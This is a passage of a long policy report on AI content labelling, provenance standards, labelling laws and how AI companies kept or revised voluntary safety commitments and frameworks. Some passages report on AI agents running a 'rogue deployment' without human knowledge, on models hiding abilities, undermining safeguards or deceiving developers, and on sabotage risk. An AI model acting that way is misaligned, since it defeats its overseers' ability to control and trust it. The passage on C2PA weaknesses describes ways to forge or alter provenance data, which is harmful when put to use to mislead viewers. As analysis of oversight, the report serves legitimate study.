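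The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published the formal robots.txt specification in 2022, is working on this limitation. One effort would let site owners state how AI systems may use their pages, as well as who may collect them. A separate draft on good practice recommends that crawlers identify themselves honestly. Both would still rely on crawler operators to cooperate, and an IETF standard has no legal force until a law or court adopts it.

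A harder problem, raised by Seiden and colleagues, is how to preserve a publisher's preferences as a page passes through several companies. A rule in a newspaper's robots.txt does not travel with the copy that a search engine sells to a chatbot maker. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap inside single companies, since web rules describe the page a server sent, not the rewritten version an AI service keeps. A new vocabulary for preferences will achieve little unless companies have to pass those preferences on.

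### American courts

The United States has no rule that treats a robots.txt line as a reservation of rights, so publishers have tried to use older laws. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025. Among other claims, it argued that collecting pages against robots.txt instructions violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That law forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film.

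The judge rejected the argument, reasoning that robots.txt is more like a sign than a fence. A crawler can read a page that the file disallows without bypassing anything, because the server sends the page to anyone who requests it. This agrees with the robots.txt standard, and the opposite ruling would probably have made every polite request on the web legally binding. The ruling leaves open whether copying the articles infringed copyright, which depends largely on fair use.

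Technical blocking may fare better than robots.txt under the American statute, because a crawler has to do something to get past it, such as pose as a browser. Whether a judge would agree probably depends on how strong the block was. In Europe, a block may not count as an express reservation of rights, which would matter if a developer obtained a blocked article from an archive or a search index. Owners would do best to use both blocking and robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues found that only 35 of the 1,433 popular sites that blocked Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024 also named them in robots.txt.

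## Whether AI labels reach the viewer

One company can honour robots.txt on its own, but labelling an AI-made video takes several, because the developer whose model generated it is usually not the company that shows it to the public. Most large developers and social media platforms have promised to cooperate on labels. Journalists have tested those promises by making AI images and videos, posting them and checking for labels.

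### Metadata and watermarks

Content Credentials, the signed metadata inside a media file, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An AI generator that follows the standard attaches a manifest listing where the file came from, how it has changed and whether AI was involved. Any later change to the manifest breaks the developer's signature. Camera makers use the same system. Leica sold the first consumer camera with it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

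A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and most platforms discard the manifest when they process an upload. Most ordinary photographs don't have one either, so a missing manifest doesn't show whether an image was made with AI.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark. Google's generators slightly change the image, sound or video in ways that people don't notice but Google's software can detect. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the manifest, but it holds far less information than a manifest. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that heavy compression or editing can defeat the detector, and that it missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

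*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining metadata with watermarks, so that a watermark can lead back to a fuller record if the metadata is lost. OpenAI has done this for images since May 2026, using Google's watermark, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

### Losses along the way

A mark has to pass through several steps before it helps a viewer. The table uses invented percentages to follow 100 AI-made images through these steps. Each percentage applies only to the images that passed the previous step.

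| Step | How it can fail | Share that passes | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | One version of the product leaves the mark out | 90% | 90 |
| The mark survives saving and uploading | A screenshot or file conversion removes it | 80% | 72 |
| The platform detects the mark | The platform reads a different format | 70% | 50 |
| The platform shows a notice | The platform uses the data only internally | 80% | 40 |
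| The viewer sees the notice | The notice sits in a description few people open | 50% | 20 |

No step loses more than half of the images, so each company can truthfully say that its own step mostly works. Yet only 20 of the 100 images reach a viewer who knows that AI made them. Improving a single step helps little. If platforms detected 95% of marks instead of 70%, the final number would rise to 27. If a sturdier watermark instead raised survival from 80% to 98%, the number would rise to 25. Getting 77 images through would require 95% at every step.

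Platforms can also read an uploaded image's manifest and show a label, but delete the manifest from the copy they publish. Viewers on that platform see the label, but anyone who downloads the image and posts it elsewhere passes it on without the manifest. A full test therefore has to check both whether the label appears and whether the published file keeps its manifest.

### One video on eight platforms

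The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of whether platforms keep AI labels and show them to viewers. In October 2025 the newspaper's journalists generated a video with Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and said that AI had created it. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube displayed a disclosure, the words "Altered or synthetic content", in a description that viewers had to open.

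TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but neither labelled this one. Meta and Pinterest had said they would label AI images but had not mentioned video, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Google told the newspaper that adoption would take time.

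The test used one video, so it can't establish a failure rate, and a different clip might have fared better. It can still show a gap in a platform's system, and all eight platforms removed the metadata, which suggests that removal was routine. The test took place more than two years after developers promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI content.

### Indicator's two audits

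Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published its first audit of AI labels in October 2025. Over three weeks, it put 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

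In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news photographs, explained why many of the labels were missing. Google and OpenAI used Content Credentials, while Meta wrote "made by AI" into ordinary photo metadata, in a field IPTC had defined. The last column of the table draws on IPTC's analysis.

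| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google and OpenAI files, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta files, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All OpenAI files, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's files |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some Meta files; it did not seem to read Content Credentials |

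LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. Each missed the files from one of three developers, which would give a score of about two thirds if the files were evenly split. Pinterest looked for both kinds of metadata but could not interpret the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used. Indicator also found that the result depended on the upload device.

These are mostly compatibility problems that engineers could fix without new science. The council recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt Content Credentials "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, said there might be real technical obstacles, but that companies should then name them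 so others could help.

Labelling improved between the two audits. Google attached Content Credentials more consistently, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the test files. TikTok's improvement is the clearest, because in 2025 it labelled no AI videos made outside its own tool. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain, since Indicator tested fewer files the second time and may have used a different mix of generators.

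Both audits tested an easy case, in which the person posting the files did nothing to hide their origin and the files came from some of the largest developers. Someone who wants to deceive can post a screenshot instead of the original file, or use a generator that adds no mark. The share of deceptive AI images that carry a label is probably much lower than Indicator's figures.

Partial labelling may mislead people. According to the Washington Post, researchers in Britain and Sri Lanka found that labels are effective at telling people that content is fake. Viewers who come to rely on labels may assume that an unlabelled image is real. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist quoted by the council, warned that incomplete labelling could affect trust online in unexpected ways.

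Platforms have made further changes since March. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). In November, X began testing a system that automatically detects and labels AI posts, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### What Meta and OpenAI left out of their files

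Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that promotes Content Credentials, and in February 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said it was important to tell people when AI had made a photorealistic image. But in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its own generator, meta.ai. The ordinary metadata it used instead is unsigned, so anyone can edit it.

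Meta has since added a different kind of mark, an invisible watermark called Content Seal, and in the summer of 2026 it released a public scanner to detect it. Reuters tested the scanner on 40 Meta AI images cropped to between a third and a half of their original size, and the scanner missed 22, according to Indicator. Meta answered that the scanner was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. That is fair, but people often crop pictures before they share them. A watermark that only Meta's scanner reads also doesn't help a viewer on LinkedIn. It is unclear whether Meta now attaches Content Credentials as well.

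OpenAI said at Sora's launch in 2025 that every Sora video carried Content Credentials. The Washington Post found that the version for software developers added neither these nor the visible logo, so any developer could have built an app that produced unmarked Sora videos. Subscribers to the most expensive plan could also download some videos without the logo.

The gap no longer affects new videos, because OpenAI has closed Sora, including the developer version. It is unclear whether OpenAI fixed the gap before then. Videos already in circulation remain hard to trace. In 2025 OpenAI said it could detect its own Sora videos "with high accuracy", but it kept that detector for internal use. The public checker it has offered since May 2026 covers images, audio files and PDFs, but not video. The EBU reports that some journalists check a screenshot from the video instead.

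### Whether a valid credential can be trusted

A label that reaches the viewer can also be wrong. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that the C2PA standard did not meet its own security goals, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They describe their study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard.

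The underlying cryptography is sound. The weaknesses come from how the standard uses it:

- The signature does not cover the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the date on which someone supposedly signed a file.
- Programs that check credentials don't have to find out whether the signing certificate is still good. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker called it invalid.
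- The standard lets a device leave some data outside the signature's protection. The researchers changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel phone, and the checker they used displayed the false location without a warning.
- Certificates expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

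The coalition certifies products, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their code. Responsible Care began similarly, with members assessing their own progress.

The coalition made certificate checks optional to protect privacy, because an online check can reveal what somebody is looking at. The researchers reply that a published list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids such lists. The coalition does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis, but it adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026. Version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

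These flaws matter less for labels on AI content than for claims that a photograph is real, because someone who wants to pass off an AI image can remove its label more easily than forge one. The Nikon case is more worrying because the AI image gained a camera's signature, which a newspaper might treat as proof that the image was real. Even an intact credential shows only who signed a file and what they stated about it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that validated provenance data does not prove that the content is true.

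### What the law requires at each step

The EU and California have now made part of this system compulsory. Their laws cover different steps.

| Step | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | New systems since 2 August 2026, older ones since 2 December | Since 2 August 2026 |
| The mark survives | It must be robust, as far as technically feasible | It must be extraordinarily difficult to remove; from 1 January 2027 large platforms may not knowingly strip it |
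| The platform finds and shows the mark | No duty for a platform that only hosts the file | Large platforms, from 1 January 2027 |
| The public can check a file | Output must be detectable; signatories of the EU code build a detector | Developers must offer a free checking tool |

Article 50 also applies to deployers, those who use a generator to make and publish something. They must visibly label deepfakes. They must also visibly label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty has exceptions, including one for tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material.

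About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labels by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can point to the code as proof that they comply with the law, whereas other companies have to show each national authority that their own method is good enough. The law therefore gives companies a reason to sign, so the code is not an attempt to pre-empt regulation.

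California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, with an effective date of 1 January 2026. In October 2025 legislators postponed it until August 2026 and added the duties for large platforms, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

On 30 September 2026 the governor signed two further changes. One of them, SB 1000, took effect immediately and extended the act from developers with more than a million monthly users to developers of any size, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 also removed the requirement that developers offer users a visible label for what they make. Developers must still embed hidden data that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. Viewers in California will therefore depend on platforms to make this data visible.

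From January, those platforms must also detect provenance data, say clearly which AI system made a file, and let users inspect the details, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). They can ignore data that does not comply or interoperate with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, so a platform could probably disregard a watermark that only its maker can read. SB 1000 should limit that problem, because developers' hidden data must also be compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

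Both rules leave much of the technical detail to the industry. C2PA is the obvious candidate for a widely adopted specification, and the companies that write it include Google, Meta and TikTok, which run platforms the law is meant to bind. The coalition can decide whether to fix a weakness in the standard without asking any legislator. Golaszewski and colleagues wanted policymakers to wait until the coalition had made improvements, including independent security audits. California's legislators went ahead and, as they had with browser privacy signals, relied on what engineers had already built.

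### The missing detectors

On 12 August 2026, ten days after the two laws took effect, Indicator published a test of the public tools that are meant to let anyone check whether a company's AI made a file. Indicator worked with the human rights organisation WITNESS and chose thirteen companies whose estimated traffic exceeded California's threshold of a million monthly users. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, smaller image companies such as Midjourney, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

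Indicator reported that seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of the law. Only one of the six available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. The journalists ran 243 tests in all.

Indicator relied on outside estimates of traffic, so a company near the threshold might not have been covered. The journalists may also have missed some tools that existed, although a tool that two specialist organisations can't find is of little use to the public. California's law was stricter than the EU's on this point. The EU required only that output be detectable and gave older systems until December, and 82 signatories of the code had agreed to build a detector.

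Still, the companies had almost two years to comply after California passed the act, including the seven-month postponement. A detector is also easier to provide than a label on a social media platform, because a company can recognise its own marks without anyone else's cooperation. If over half of these companies missed that deadline, compliance with the duties that depend on cooperation is likely to be poor at first too.

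The penalties may be part of the explanation. California can fine a company $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, according to TechInformed. A company without a detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million, assuming one violation a day. That could hurt a start-up but hardly matters to Google or Meta. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent, if national authorities use it. Poland's AI office began work only on 28 October, and 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) describes it as the first national enforcement body to be fully set up. Common EU standards for marking were still unfinished when the last grace period ended on 2 December.

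The laws seem to have made companies act faster. OpenAI kept its Sora detector private in 2025, but it opened a public image checker in May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, two days before the deadline. Meta and TikTok released public detectors the same summer. Some of the companies in Indicator's test committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. Three years of voluntary pledges had produced few tools that the public could use, mainly Google's. OpenAI presents its image and audio work as an effort to build trust, so the deadline may not be the only reason for it. It began marking text in October 2026, only in the EU, and said this was "to comply with the EU AI Act".

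Legislators also adjusted the law through SB 1000, passed weeks after Indicator's test. It lets a developer meet its duty through another company's tool, and excuses the tool from recognising minor changes such as cropping or resizing as AI alterations. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that it would address "implementation challenges". Shared tools could serve the public better than a dozen separate ones, since a person who finds a suspicious picture rarely knows which company's detector to try. But they could also let a developer without a detector comply by linking to someone else's website. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they agree with one another, which the approved C2PA checkers did not always do.

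Nobody yet knows whether the laws have led to viewers seeing more labels, because the duty on platforms has not begun. Instagram did not break California law in March 2026 when it failed to label 90 of Indicator's 105 images. From 1 January 2027, a large platform that ignores the Content Credentials on a Google or OpenAI image can be in breach of California law.

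## The record of voluntary safety commitments

The promise to mark AI-made content was one of eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The others included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Outsiders cannot check these by posting a video and looking for a label, so researchers have judged the companies mainly by their published documents, although a few reviewers have recently seen some internal evidence.

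### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The text was three pages long, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. The researchers gathered what the 16 companies had published up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers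 separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had had the least time to meet its commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
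|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-made audio and images, and help people detect them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change, and public education | 35% |
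| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |

The last figure depends on the score for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues name it among the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security, but give it full marks in their detailed table. The average is 17% with the zero and 23% with full marks, and weight security ranks last in both cases.

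The watermarking score is the highest but the least informative. Companies that made no audio or image generators passed its indicators automatically, and the eight that did make them averaged 84%. The indicators also measured whether a company had marking technology, not whether labels reached viewers. Meta got full marks, yet Instagram labelled only 14% of the AI images in Indicator's 2026 audit.

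A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document showing that it had kept that part of its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish, so some companies that scored zero probably did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues argue in defense of the rule that the companies made these promises publicly and control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. The rule is harshest on weight security, because publishing too much detail could help a thief. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all described some of their protections, so the need for secrecy cannot fully explain the eleven zeroes in that area.

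The scoring could also be generous, since a company got credit for a step that matched a promise even if it acted against that promise elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. In the Responsible Care programme, by contrast, the firms that joined tended to be heavier polluters. The high scores do not show that the commitments changed what the leading companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once. They suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

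### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises at an international AI summit in Seoul. Nine of them had signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, the French developer Mistral, and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

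METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten of them had signed the commitments in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Several had published in the last days before the Paris summit. The six signatories without a published framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but published it after six.

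Independent graders have given the published frameworks low marks. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The same month, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute campaigns for much stricter controls on AI, and its demanding standard lowers the grades, but its ranking broadly agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method.

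Such graders can assess only what companies publish. In a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. All four companies had frameworks at the time.

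### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic published the first major framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model became dangerous in a particular way. PC Gamer quotes the original clause, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

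Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then. The table lists the most important changes and the company's reasons for them, from the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Looser | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
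| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | The original threshold was too low to justify those safeguards |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development | Tighter | Such models could outpace efforts to assess risk |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
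| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from users |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do; it must publish regular risk reports and safety goals | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| April 2026 | An outside trust may demand external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given in the change log |
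| July 2026 | Narrower definition of the threshold for AI-accelerated research | Looser | The threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in its public risk reports | Tighter | Its previous report already did so |

Some of the looser clauses have convincing technical reasons. For example, a company that must run full tests every three months may repeat old tests instead of building better ones. The insider exemption is harder to defend because of its timing. Anthropic added it on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had quietly weakened the security requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic's explanation could still be correct, but a company that knows when its next model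 will launch has an interest in an easier standard.

### The end of the unconditional pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its best-known promise, which was to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

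Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it had found its own thresholds unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests could not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared before it finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

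An executive put the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now regard all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. Defenders reply that Anthropic had always kept the right to amend the policy, and that earlier versions said it might lower safeguards if rivals did not match them. Critics answer that people inside and outside the company understood the promise as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one in 2023 if it had meant to. Both descriptions of the text are fair, but the public remembered the promise to pause, and Anthropic received credit for it.

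The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close rivals have strong safeguards, it must match them. Neither duty applies if one close rival has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In that case it has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

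If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to other developers, it still needs the approval of both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its directors. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

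### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rivals clauses

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that version. It stopped treating persuasion as a danger to test for before release, saying that its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies could deal with the problem. Its former safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that it had also dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and complained that its list of changes did not mention this. OpenAI also added new research areas to the framework, including models that hide their abilities or undermine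 safeguards.

Google DeepMind has mostly strengthened its commitments. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company promised to have its testing in place by early 2025. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and a plan for detecting models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

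Google began treating mass manipulation as a severe risk five months after OpenAI stopped doing so. Both companies could cite better knowledge, but at least one must have been influenced by something else or have read the same evidence very differently.

All three developers now have a clause that lets them take account of what their rivals do.

| Developer | Date | What may change if rivals are less careful | Stated limits |
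|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts the safeguards in its framework | It describes them as recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Its safeguards, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Its duty to delay a model | It must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and trust |

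The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if a careless competitor releases an equally dangerous model. Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The clauses could bring about the same result, because if each company may relax when another has, a single careless developer can loosen everyone else's obligations. OpenAI's version limits this best, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. A developer can only apply any of these clauses honestly if it knows its rivals' safeguards, and Wang and colleagues found that companies disclose very little about some safeguards.

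### The case for revising the frameworks

Developers argue that a fixed policy would soon become a bad one. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat programs in 2023. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks without supervision. Tests from 2023 would miss many current dangers, and some old thresholds would trigger expensive safeguards for models that turned out to be harmless.

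Anthropic also has evidence that its original promises worked. It says that the need to meet its ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and legislators later drew on the idea.

Anthropic recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which developers must justify their models' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. This suggests that its policy is not meant only to pre-empt regulation, since a company that wanted to keep lawmakers away would be unlikely to publish such a recommendation.

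Learning cannot explain everything, though. If new knowledge were the only reason for revisions, they should be about equally likely to tighten or loosen burdensome duties. Anthropic has added thresholds, but most of its recent tightening concerns reports, reviews and disclosure, and the largest change to what it must do was the removal of a duty to stop. One would expect this pattern if disclosure is much less burdensome than delay, but also if Anthropic is right that a lone pause is useless, so the pattern alone is not enough to determine its motives.

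### Frameworks tested in use

The frameworks have sometimes led companies to act before they were sure a model was dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT's new agent as highly capable in biology, also without definitive evidence. In both cases, the framework changed how the company released the model but did not prevent the release.

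Google did less well when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The testing may well have happened on time, but the public had no way to know.

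Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The gap affected protections against known chemical and biological weapons, the area for which Anthropic had built ASL-3, and the company revised its earlier assessment for the worse as a result. Anthropic's report also raised the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Outsiders learned all this only because Anthropic's new policy requires regular risk reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind when he saw how much the company revealed.

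### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports since October 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low. Its later reviews were more critical, and Anthropic changed its reports in response. In March 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after the review. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic again prepared a new version.

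The terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. For two reviews that METR published in November 2026, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something.

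METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for both safety and business, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

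METR's November reviews concerned the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that such acceleration could bring on every other danger too fast for safety work to keep up. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

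Anthropic's own example shows how much faster "double" is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together that amounts to a 9-fold gain. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). At the normal rate of 3-fold a year, that is three years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its reviews, estimates that researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast to sustain this, because good ideas become harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls that figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

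Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of 2. It was less confident in the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it, but a factor above 2 still seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

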